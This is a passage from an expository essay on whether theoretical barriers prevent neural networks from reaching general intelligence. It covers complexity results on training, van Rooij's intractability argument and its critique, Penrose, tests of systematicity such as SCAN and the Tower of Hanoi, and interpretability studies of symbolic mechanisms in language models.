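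Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit. The model writes down the arrangement of the cups after the first shuffle, reads it back as part of its input, applies the second shuffle, and continues. Each written token brings another pass through the network, so no single pass has to do anything difficult. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers allowed a polynomial number of such steps (at most some fixed power of the input length) can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. So the barrier, if there is one, applies to models that must answer at once and not to reasoning models, provided these have enough room for the working and have learned which steps to write.

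### Can training find the weights?

In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training can be hard even for a network with three units, two hidden and one output, that all use Rosenblatt's all-or-nothing threshold. They showed that deciding whether any weights would make the network classify a given list of examples correctly is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and P is the class it can solve in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

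The proof turns a puzzle already known to be NP-complete into a training problem. There are n people and a list of committees, and one has to divide the people between two rooms so that no committee is entirely in one room. Give the network one input per person and these examples:

- all inputs off: the answer is yes
- one person's input on: the answer is no (one example for each person)
- the inputs of all the members of a committee on: the answer is yes (one example for each committee)

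A few extra examples can force the network to answer yes only when both hidden units are on. Each person alone must then switch off at least one hidden unit, and the person goes in that unit's room. A whole committee cannot end up in room 1, because the first unit is on when every input is off, so each person in that room must have a negative weight large enough to switch it off. A committee made up of these people would also switch it off, and the network would wrongly answer no. The same holds for room 2, so weights that fit the examples give a valid division of the people. A valid division also gives weights that fit the examples, so the two problems are equally hard.

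This result doesn't prevent training in practice because developers can use more than two hidden units. With as many hidden units as examples, they can usually fix the hidden weights at random and find the output weights by solving linear equations. They also don't choose training examples to be as hard as possible to fit. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found that standard image networks could learn random labels for their training pictures, so fitting the data was not the difficulty. Worst-case hardness is often a poor guide to how hard a problem is in practice. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) observes that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP.

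Gradient descent fails badly on some problems, though. Suppose there are 100 inputs, each on or off, and the right answer is whether an odd number of a secret set of 50 are on. A network can represent this rule, and a little over 100 random examples are usually enough to identify the secret inputs by solving linear equations. But a guess that gets one of the 50 inputs wrong agrees with the right answer exactly half the time, which is no better than a guess that gets them all wrong. Improving the guess therefore doesn't reduce the error until the guess is perfect. *The subset parity learning problem* compares this to hunting for treasure with a device that answers "warmer" or "colder" almost entirely at random.

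Intermediate steps help here too. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved in a 2025 paper that gradient methods need a very large number of updates to learn such a rule from final answers alone. A simple transformer could learn the rule in a single update when the training examples also gave the answers for small groups of inputs, which the network could then combine. Networks trained on human writing should benefit, since it includes many worked solutions, but the method helps less with skills that nobody has written out.

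### How much data does it need?

Suppose a rule gives a yes-or-no answer based on three yes-or-no inputs, and a learner has seen the answers to six of the eight possible cases. The other two cases can have four combinations of answers, all consistent with what the learner has seen. Any prediction it makes for one of these cases is right in two of the four combinations. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 generalises this to show that, averaged over all possible rules, every learning method does only as well as guessing on cases it hasn't seen.

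A learning method can succeed only if it prefers some rules to others and those preferences, called its inductive bias, suit the problem. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* gives the example of convolutional networks, whose design suits natural images. The theorem also averages over all possible rules, most of which nobody needs a machine to learn. There are 2^1,048,576 rules with 20 yes-or-no inputs, and fewer than 2^1001 of them have a program of up to 1,000 bits. Almost all the rest look like pure noise. The theorem would be a problem for networks only if the rules they had to learn in practice were like that.

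It is still surprising that huge networks generalise. Statisticians used to expect a model with more weights than examples to memorise them. Zhang's networks could memorise, yet the same networks did well on new pictures when the labels were real. Much of the explanation is that gradient descent is more likely to reach some of the solutions that fit than others. Suppose that two weights start at 0 and the only requirement is w₁ + w₂ = 2. The pairs (1, 1) and (100, −98) both fit. But the gradient is always the same for both weights, so they rise together and stop at (1, 1), the solution with the smallest weights. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described double descent, a pattern that fits this account. As a model grows, its error on new cases can rise until the model is just large enough to fit the training data, and then fall again. At the peak, very few solutions fit, and they may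 swing widely between the training examples. Larger models have many solutions that fit, including smoother ones.

The other part concerns how to measure complexity. Suppose a network fits all m of its training examples and somebody can compress it to k bits, using a code fixed in advance. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − p, its error rate on new cases from the same source is at most

(k ln 2 + ln(1/p)) / m.

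For a million examples, 10,000 bits and p = 0.01, this is about 0.7%. Counting every bit of 10 million 32-bit weights instead gives 222, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. A large network can therefore still have a useful guarantee if it can be described in few enough bits. Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in 2025 that ideas like this explain most of what people find mysterious about deep learning, and that other flexible models behave the same way. That year Marc Finzi and colleagues derived a similar guarantee for language models trained with the best balance between number of weights and amount of text. It limits the gap between their loss on training text and on new text, and the limit shrinks as the models grow.

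In theory, the ideal learner is in some respects a symbolic method that looks for the shortest program that fits the data, rather than a network. But Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that even deciding whether a short program fits is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Training a large network avoids this search because it finds a solution that happens to be simple but need not be the shortest. This is an advantage over symbolic learning, though only a worst-case theorem supports it.

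### Van Rooij's proof that learning general AI is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make the most ambitious formal case for a barrier. They accept that human thought is a computation. They give their imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, error-free examples of what people do in different situations and let her use any learning method, present or future. They call her task AI-by-Learning.

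She receives a limit K on the length of her program and a way of sampling pairs of situations and behaviours from a distribution D. A situation s is a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that a person might show in situation s. With a probability that isn't negligible, she must find a program A, no longer than K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

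The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is a non-negligible margin, meaning it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. This is a very low standard. If five of 100 possible behaviours are suitable, guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and her program only has to do slightly better.

The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody supplies samples of n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either an efficient program of at most k bits always gives the right label, or no program of that length does appreciably better than a coin toss. The puzzle is to work out which. Hirahara's theorem shows that it is NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

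1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Take any instance of the puzzle. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and set K = k.
3. Run the method many times, and test each program it produces on fresh samples.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

The method will almost certainly find something better than chance in one of its runs if a perfect program exists, and it can't if none exists. A fast method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, so if the puzzle is intractable, AI-by-Learning is too. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". They add that engineers can't avoid this problem by modelling one ability at a time, because a fast way of building the parts and joining them would be a fast way of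 building the whole.

Guerzhoy objects in *Barriers* that D changes meaning. In the task description it is the distribution of human behaviour, but in step 2 it is whatever distribution the puzzle supplies. A method might learn well from human behaviour and fail on the puzzle, in which case there is no contradiction. Van Rooij and colleagues have proved that no fast method can learn from every distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, which is a different and much less surprising result.

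Guerzhoy points out that nothing in the mathematics is specific to people. The same argument would "prove" that no network can learn the labels in ImageNet, even though AlexNet learned them in 2012, or learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. He also compares the argument to calling a particular logic problem hard because it belongs to SAT, a family that is NP-complete, when some members of that family are easy, such as those in which every clause has only two parts. This objection seems decisive against the proof, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is easy to learn, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does.

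Van Rooij and colleagues might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can follow almost any algorithm with pen and paper, including ones that scramble their input like a cryptographic code, and that human behaviour therefore contains unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy replies that the written working would then be part of the data and might make learning easier, as it did for Kim and Suzuki's transformer. If somebody deliberately removes the working, the task is hard but no longer very interesting. A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, gives the theorem with the condition "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Choosing a convolutional network or a transformer means making such assumptions.

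According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has stressed that the proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. This narrows the proof's scope but still admits scrambled codes and nonsense strings that no person would produce, so it doesn't close the gap. A later review by van Rooij and Guest, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the result as established and doesn't discuss the objection.

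Hirahara's account of his theorem suggests a second weakness in van Rooij and colleagues' argument. In his hard cases, it is easy to find a rule that fits the data by solving linear equations, but hard to decide whether a much shorter program would also fit. The easy rule needs about one bit per input, to record whether that input counts. The hard cases must therefore set K below roughly n, which makes the program shorter than a description of the situation. Language models are much larger than their inputs. Seventy billion 16-bit weights hold about 10¹² bits, whereas a prompt of 100,000 tokens contains fewer than two million. Van Rooij and colleagues could avoid this problem by using other theorems, since assumptions from cryptography also imply that some rules are hard to learn even when the learned program can be of any practical length. Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026), in *Non-Levin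 NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions*, prove further hardness results for learning, using one assumption from cryptography and one about the length of proofs. But these results concern learning methods that must work for every distribution, so Guerzhoy's objection would still apply.

The proof that the puzzle is intractable assumes that NP-complete problems have no fast randomised algorithm. This unproved assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, and the proof needs it because Hirahara's reduction uses randomness. The proof doesn't need the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). P versus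 NP remains open, as The New York Times (2026) explains in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. For example, an algorithm that took 2^√n steps would contradict the hypothesis but still be far too slow to put 3-SAT in P.

NP-hardness alone doesn't imply a timescale, though Van Rooij and Guest give one when they write that the sun will die before machine learning produces general AI. Nor does NP-hardness establish how complex a situation has to be before learning becomes impractical, so the theorem can't show whether that point lies below or far above human-level intelligence.

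### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) the physicist Roger Penrose argued for a more fundamental barrier, which would rule out every computer program, trained or written by hand. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. (A consistent system never proves both a statement and its opposite.) Here is the argument in outline:

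1. Suppose that a program F can prove exactly the mathematical statements that human mathematicians can establish.
2. From F one can construct a statement G that amounts to "F does not prove G".
3. If F is consistent, it can't prove G, and so G is true.
4. Mathematicians can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
5. They can therefore establish something that F can't prove, which contradicts the first step.

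The trouble is in step 4. Step 3 shows only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematicians must know that F is consistent. But F would be an enormously complicated program that matches all their mathematical abilities, and there is no reason to think they could tell whether it is consistent. Mathematicians have been wrong about far simpler systems. Gottlob Frege published what looked like secure foundations for arithmetic in 1893, and Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1901.

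Penrose accepts that individual mathematicians make mistakes but holds that they can recognise and correct them, and that mathematics done with enough care is sound. *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) contains a version of his argument in which the mathematicians don't need to examine F. They suppose that they are F and rely on knowing that their own methods are sound. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that this knowledge leads to a contradiction even if we don't assume that the mind is a program. If he is right, Penrose's reasoning shows that we can't be certain of our own soundness, and a computer could be in the same position.

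The argument also has little bearing on today's neural networks. Gödel's theorem limits systems that never contradict themselves, and language models sometimes do. Alan Turing pointed out in the 1940s that such theorems don't apply to a machine that is allowed to make mistakes. The important theorems that AI systems have now proved don't refute Penrose, because each proof lies within some formal system. But general AI only has to do mathematics as well as people do, with the same risk of error, and Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent that.

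Penrose concludes that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate. Guerzhoy notes that thought could still be a computation, but one that no Turing machine could carry out. Nobody has found such a process in the brain, and the argument from Gödel does not show that there must be one.

### Are minds too complex to model?

Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of a human being. They base this claim on their definition of a complex system, not on Gödel. Such a system keeps changing, is driven by outside energy, behaves differently in different contexts, and is often chaotic, meaning tiny differences grow rapidly. In their view, existing mathematics can describe such systems only in fragments.

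Repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) can produce a chaotic sequence. A small error in the starting number roughly doubles at each step on average, so an error of one ten-billionth ruins any forecast after about 33 steps. Nobody can predict such a sequence for long from measurements, but a one-line program can produce sequences that behave the same way. So people can build a system like an existing one even if they can't predict what the existing one will do. A general AI likewise doesn't have to predict what a particular person will say next, which other people can't do either.

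The other properties are harder to dismiss, but Landgrebe and Smith conclude too quickly that without an adequate model, no machine could have general intelligence. General AI doesn't need an exact model. Weather is also driven, chaotic and sensitive to context, and forecasters' approximate models are still useful about a week ahead. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that no approximation could ever be good enough to support intelligent behaviour. The limits of present-day mathematics don't show this, and would only make general AI impractical for now. Engineers also don't have to write the model down, since training finds the weights, and evolution produced brains without any model.

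Landgrebe and Smith's argument about change is stronger. The formula for compressed networks, like other guarantees of its kind, no longer holds when new cases come from a different source than the training data. A language model with frozen weights can adapt to an unfamiliar situation only by using what is in its input. People can handle unfamiliar situations at least some of the time. No theorem establishes how well a trained network can do so, because that depends on whether it has learned general rules or only the regularities of its training data.

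## Tests of whether networks can reason with rules and symbols

The two ways to test whether a network has learned a general rule are to give it familiar parts in combinations it wasn't trained on and to examine what its units compute. Philosophers and psychologists were arguing about the likely results well before anyone had networks good enough to test.

### The argument from "John loves Mary"

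In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this property systematicity. A theory based on symbols explains it easily, because it treats the thought as symbols for John, loving and Mary placed in a structure with one slot for the lover and another for the person loved. Anyone who has those symbols and slots can form the reverse thought by swapping John and Mary. Nothing about a neural network guarantees systematicity. A programmer could train one to handle "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John".

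Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that supporters of networks faced a dilemma. If a network has no structured symbols inside, it can't explain why thought is systematic. If it does have them, it only runs a symbol system, as a chip runs a program. Their argument is therefore about explanation as much as performance. Even a network that handled every new sentence perfectly would not refute it, because they could reply that the network must have symbols somewhere inside.

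Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) recount in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that critics answered Fodor and Pylyshyn by arguing that specially designed networks can be more systematic, and people less systematic, than the two had claimed. For example, people's knowledge of the world interferes when they judge whether an argument is logically valid.

Gary Marcus described the problem in terms of variables. A rule such as "the output is the same as the input" holds for any input x, including new ones. In the 1990s Marcus trained networks to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which end in 0, such as 0010 and 1010. People who have seen the same examples answer 1111 when given 1111, but his networks answered 1110. Backpropagation explains the mistake, because a weight whose input is always 0 has a gradient of 0 and never changes. The weights from the last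 input unit therefore kept their random starting values, while the rest of the network learned to output 0 as the last digit.

Babies seem to do better. In 1999 Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds about two minutes of made-up sentences with the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga". They then played sentences made of new syllables. The babies paid attention for longer when these sentences had a different pattern, such as ABB, so they had learned something that didn't depend on the particular syllables.

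### New combinations of familiar words

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the argument with an experiment called SCAN. It has 20,910 simple commands, each paired with the actions that carry it out. For example, "jump twice" is paired with JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, including LSTMs, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. When they divided the commands at random, the best network got more than 99% right. In a harder version, the training commands included "jump" only by itself, but the full range of commands for other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run twice". Anyone who knows what "twice" means can work out "jump twice" from these, but the best network got only 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. Networks trained on short sequences of actions also did badly on longer ones, getting at most about 21% right.

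Five years later Lake and Baroni published a training method that fixed much of this without a new kind of network. They first taught 25 people a small invented language in which "dax" meant a red circle and "dax fep" meant three red circles. After studying 14 examples, people got 81% of new phrases right on average. Lake and Baroni then trained a small transformer on 100,000 similar exercises, changing the meanings of the words each time. Memorising that "dax" is red didn't help, so the network had to learn to work out meanings from the examples in each exercise. It then got 82% right on the language that people had learned, and made some of the same kinds of mistakes. Griffiths and colleagues point out that a purely symbolic model fits people's answers less well, since people use shortcuts that break the rules.

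This is meta-learning, in which a network is trained to learn. It shows that an ordinary transformer can be about as systematic as people on such a task. But the training covered the very kind of generalisation that the test required. The method still failed completely on SCAN's longer sequences, which required a kind of generalisation that the training had not covered.

Large language models get similar practice from ordinary text, which contains many small tasks with examples. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave an OpenAI model 14 examples of how to break a SCAN command into parts, and it got more than 99% of the commands right, even the long ones. The same model got only 16% right with ordinary step-by-step prompting. So it could follow a method for combining parts more reliably than it could come up with one. But SCAN had been on the web for four years, so the model may have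 seen some of it in training.

Later experiments suggest that scale helps if the data are varied enough. In 2025 Florian Redhardt and colleagues found that plain networks learned to handle new combinations as they and their training sets grew, provided the training tasks covered the possibilities well. Arnas Uselis and colleagues, cited in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026), likewise found that the variety of combinations in the data mattered most for image networks. This fits the uneven record that Griffiths and colleagues describe. Language models can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, while image generators sometimes attach a property to the wrong object or fail on combinations that are rare in their data.

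### The Tower of Hanoi

Long puzzles test whether a model can apply the same rule hundreds of times without losing its place. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver must move a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The solver may move only one disc at a time and may never place a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N discs takes 2^N − 1 moves, so five discs need 31 moves and eight need 255.

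In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models: OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from R1. The models had to write out every move without running programs, and a simulator checked the moves. Claude 3.7 was nearly perfect with five discs. The models' accuracy began to drop sharply at seven or eight discs and soon fell to about zero. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt made no real difference.

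The models were also inconsistent across puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs, Claude 3.7 made about 100 correct moves before its first mistake. In River Crossing, where actors and their agents must share a boat under certain restrictions, it failed after about four moves, though the puzzle could be solved in 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, the models relied more on familiarity than a general problem-solver would.

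The best-known reply was *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Its human author credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, and Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, calls it an error-ridden joke that hundreds of thousands of people shared. But it was right on some points. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes, along with towers of more than 12 discs because of concerns about the output limit. They could fairly answer that the models had already failed with three pairs, and that with eight discs the first wrong move came after about 40 moves, far short of the limit.

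The *Comment* also reported that, in preliminary tests, models could write a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 discs. Apple's team replied that such programs are very common in the training data. That is a good reason not to count the program as a discovery, but it also means that the models had the right procedure available and failed to carry it out.

Occasional mistakes at a constant rate don't explain Apple's results, although they can produce what looks like a collapse. With a 1% chance of a mistake at each move, a model would solve five discs 73% of the time (0.99³¹) and eight discs only 8% of the time (0.99²⁵⁵). But to be nearly perfect on five discs, a model can get at most about 0.2% of its moves wrong, and at that rate it would still solve eight discs 60% of the time. Mistakes per move evidently became more common as the towers grew. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example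 of how this can happen. A small model, Qwen3-4B, made 22 correct moves with seven discs, then lost track of where the discs were and put disc 5 on the smaller disc 3. It made 40 more moves and reported that it had finished.

A more careful reply, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), repeated the tests and confirmed one of Apple's two most discussed failures, on the Tower of Hanoi. Models still had trouble at around eight discs even when they were allowed to solve the puzzle a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer was not the whole problem. The other failure, on River Crossing, largely disappeared when the puzzles had solutions, with models managing more than 100 pairs.

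In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues got GPT-4.1-mini, a small and by then dated model, to solve the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. For each move, a program gave the model the strategy and the current position in several separate calls, then chose the answer by vote. A network can therefore apply the rule reliably when a simple program divides up the work.

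Shojaee and colleagues found evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 were bad at carrying out long, exact procedures in a single attempt. That evidence is too narrow to support their suggestion that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers". Developers have replaced those models several times since, so the numbers of discs at which they failed are out of date. AI systems have also produced long machine-checked proofs, in which one invalid step would invalidate the whole proof, although they can use a proof checker to find their errors.

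### A robot with and without a planner

In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) at Tufts University compared a hybrid system with π0, a vision-language-action model, on a version of the Tower of Hanoi in which a simulated robot arm moved numbered blocks between three areas of a table. π0 is a network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. They trained it further on 300 demonstrations of the puzzle or parts of it.

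The hybrid learned from 50 demonstrations of moving one block onto another, none of which showed the puzzle being solved. A solver derived a symbolic rule from these demonstrations and from labels that people had added. *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025), which introduced the method, gives the rule learned for the Tower of Hanoi: an object may move onto a larger one if nothing is on top of either, and the move clears whatever it was resting on. A conventional planner uses the rule to find a sequence of moves, and small neural networks locate the blocks and move the robot arm.

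| System | One move | Three blocks | Four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 99% | 95% | 78% |
| π0, told only to play the game | 87% | 34% | 0% |
| π0, given each step of a correct plan | 59.6% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the gap on three blocks could come from errors in carrying out moves rather than in reasoning. Three blocks take seven moves, and a robot that completes each move 87% of the time will complete seven in a row about 38% of the time (0.87⁷), close to the actual 34%. The same calculation gives 93% for the hybrid and 3% for π0 with a correct plan, which are also close to the actual results. Duggan and colleagues likewise attribute most of the network's failures to missed grasps and target positions. The network failed every time even when a planner had done all the reasoning.

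The four-block puzzle is a better test of rules, because neither system had trained on a four-block tower. The hybrid's rule doesn't specify a number of blocks, so it applied to the new puzzle unchanged. Based on the 87% figure, π0 should have solved about 12% of the games (0.87¹⁵), but it solved none. It tended to repeat the movements for three blocks and head for the wrong area on the first move. Marcus described this kind of failure in the 1990s. However, π0 made the same mistake when it had the right instructions for each step, so it was failing to follow instructions as well as failing to work out a plan.

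Marcus reads the study as vindicating Apple's paper. He writes that the networks worked well on small versions of the puzzle and broke down on larger ones, but the better network failed two times in three on the smallest version. He concedes that the hybrid is purpose-built, and that a general system would have to work out what each new situation requires. The hybrid's builders had also chosen a task that suits a planner. Whatever explains the networks' failures, the hybrid had a clear advantage in training time, at 34 minutes compared with about 40 hours for π0, and it used about an eightieth of the energy.

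The study tested one robot network, and better training may close much of the gap. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised another such network's success rate from 17.3% to 97.6% on a standard set of long tasks. But Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, still call these models brittle when a procedure has many dependent steps. Adding symbolic structure has also helped less elsewhere than it did at Tufts. In *NS-VLA* (2026), it raised the success rate on a real robot arm from 40% to 60%.

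Duggan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to plan from pictures of the start and the goal. It gave the best possible plan 84% of the time and an invalid one otherwise, while two much smaller models never gave a valid plan. So a larger network already had, imperfectly, the planning ability that π0 seemed to lack.

### Inside a language model: one problem step by step

Behaviour alone can't settle the dispute, because Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted that any network that succeeds will turn out to have symbols inside. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for them in Llama 3 70B, a language model whose weights Meta has made public. They used the patterns from Marcus's experiment with babies, but with random words in place of syllables. Suppose the prompt contains these three lines:

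- river cup river
- moon desk moon
- salt dog …

The next word should be "salt". The words are unrelated, so the model can't rely on which words tend to occur together to find the answer. It was right 95% of the time.

A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers, which each layer updates. Parts called attention heads carry information from one word to another. A head computes a query for the word it is working on, and a key and a value for that word and each earlier one. It compares the query with the keys, then adds up the values, giving the most weight to the words whose keys match best. Yang and colleagues found three groups of heads that work in sequence to solve the problem.

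1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, work on the last word of each complete line. For the second "river", the best match is the first "river". The value that the head passes on mostly records where the match was, in first place, and not which word it was. The second "river" now carries a label that amounts to "A", and so does the second "moon".
2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, work at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce a word. They collect the labels from the ends of the earlier lines. Both are A, so they predict that an A comes next.
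3. Retrieval heads, in the later layers, find the word that has the role A in the unfinished line, and copy it. The model answers "salt".

The last step is what programmers call dereferencing, which means using a variable's name to fetch its value.

It would be easy to read such an explanation into a network, so the researchers tested it by copying activity from one prompt into another. A second prompt might have the pattern ABB: "cup river river", "desk moon moon", "dog salt …". The complete lines still end in "river" and "moon", but those words now have the role B. The researchers would then copy a head's output for these two words from the second prompt into the first. If the output only identifies the word, the model's answer should not change, because the words are the same. If it carries the role, the model should now answer "dog".

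Yang and colleagues measured how far the transplant moved the model's score for "dog" relative to its score for "salt". If the difference went from −5 to +2, for example, the effect would be 7. A fairly small set of heads had large effects, at the places and in the order that the three steps require. As the researchers switched off these heads, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off other heads in the same layers instead, they had to remove nearly all the heads in the model to do as much damage.

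The labels were not perfectly abstract, though, because the outputs of the symbol abstraction heads still contained traces of the particular words. This might help explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. The experiment also covered only one model and one very simple kind of rule, so we can't infer from it how a model reasons about a legal dispute or a proof.

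### Replacing a network's states with an equation

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) asked the broader question of how networks store structure. A network has to record who does what, because just adding together the lists of numbers for "dogs", "chase" and "cats" would give the same result for "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs".

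An old proposal by Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, is to multiply each item (the filler) by a code for its position (the role) and add up the products. Let the letters A, B and C be the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and let the roles "first" and "second" be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then:

- CA = 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1)
- AC = 1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (1, 3)

Without the roles, both would come to 4. In a real network the fillers and roles would be long lists of numbers, and the network might stretch and rotate the result beyond recognition. The general formula is E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, where f is a filler, r is a role, ⊗ multiplies each number in the filler by each number in the role, W stretches and rotates the sum, and b shifts it.

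McCoy and colleagues first trained small networks to reverse lists of up to six letters. They fitted the formula to the networks' internal states, then replaced those states with the ones the formula produced and ran the rest of the network. When each letter's role recorded its distance from both ends of the list, the networks still reversed at least 99.98% of the lists correctly. When all the letters had the same role, the networks did badly, as expected if order matters. This kind of structure also appeared in transformers and in networks without attention.

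They then did the same with GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, logic, Python code and three ways of rewriting English sentences. At every layer, they replaced the model's states for the changing part of every problem. With the best set of roles, accuracy fell by less than 2.4 percentage points on every task.

The researchers also used the formula to make precise edits. Given −2 + 3 × −4, GPT-OSS answers −14. When they subtracted the formula's term for "3 in this position" and added the one for "8 in this position", the model answered −34, the correct answer with 8 in place of 3. This type of edit worked about 98% of the time. They could also move "polite" from the tourists to the economists in a sentence. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90%.

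The test closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument used combinations that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. For example, they fitted it without any list that had C in third place, then used it to predict the network's state for such lists. If the network stored "C in third place" as a single item, unrelated to C elsewhere, the prediction could only be a guess. For almost all the networks, the predictions were much better than guesses, and GPT-OSS passed on every task except arithmetic. So these networks store "John" as lover and "John" as loved one in related ways.

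These results are limited because people proposed the roles, and for GPT-OSS the best ones were specific to each task, such as "adjective that describes the object". The formula describes the states well, but doesn't explain how the network computes or uses them.

Networks with such orderly states still generalise badly in some experiments, which is also puzzling. In 2020 Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen found that networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may organise only the combinations it includes. C in third place was new to the formula but not to the network. A network could therefore represent the combinations in its training data systematically but have no reliable way to represent others.

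### Varied data matter more than design

If that is right, more varied training should produce more general symbols. Li and Webb tested this by training small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. To measure how symbolic a network was, they changed the internal label from A to B, or from B to A, and counted how often the answer switched to match, which they call the flip rate.

With 200 training examples, the flip rate was near zero and the networks failed on new examples. With 100,000 examples, the flip rate was 100%. Variety also mattered when the number of examples was large. A vocabulary of 100 words gave a flip rate of 5%, and one of 500 words gave nearly 100%. Training on ten rules instead of two, with the vocabulary still at 100 words, raised the rate from 5% to 95%.

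In another version, each word had only one role during training, so a network could succeed by memorising which were A words and which were B words. All the networks scored close to 100% on ordinary test questions, but the flip rate fell almost to zero. When Li and Webb swapped the words' roles, networks with small vocabularies failed, while those with large ones still did well. The ordinary test scores had not shown which networks had learned the rule. Marcus's even numbers were an extreme case of the same problem, because nothing in the training data connected the last digit with the general rule.

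The design of the network made little difference. Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that seem suited to handling symbols, and the flip rate stayed at about 90% or higher. A plain multilayer network without attention reached 100%, though it took about twice as many training steps. This counts against the idea that symbolic reasoning needs a special built-in mechanism, at least for rules this simple. The small networks developed symbol abstraction heads, as Llama does, but applied the rule differently.

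### Approximate symbols, or only behaviour that looks symbolic?

McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks learn approximate symbol systems. They call their view limitivism, since a network approaches a true symbol system as a limit without quite reaching it. In an experiment that supports this view especially well, they trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's internal state at the full stop. It got 71% of complicated sentences exactly right from GPT-OSS's real states and 96% from the formula's tidier versions of those states, although it had never trained on the tidier versions. The real states therefore seem to contain the symbolic structure with something else mixed in.

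That something else may be noise, or it may be useful. Much of language is a matter of degree, and a system that can apply its rules loosely might handle it better than one that can't. We can't tell from this experiment, because reconstructing a sentence word for word favors exactness. To find out, researchers would have to remove the something else from a model's states during a less exact task, such as judging a metaphor, and see whether the model did better or worse.

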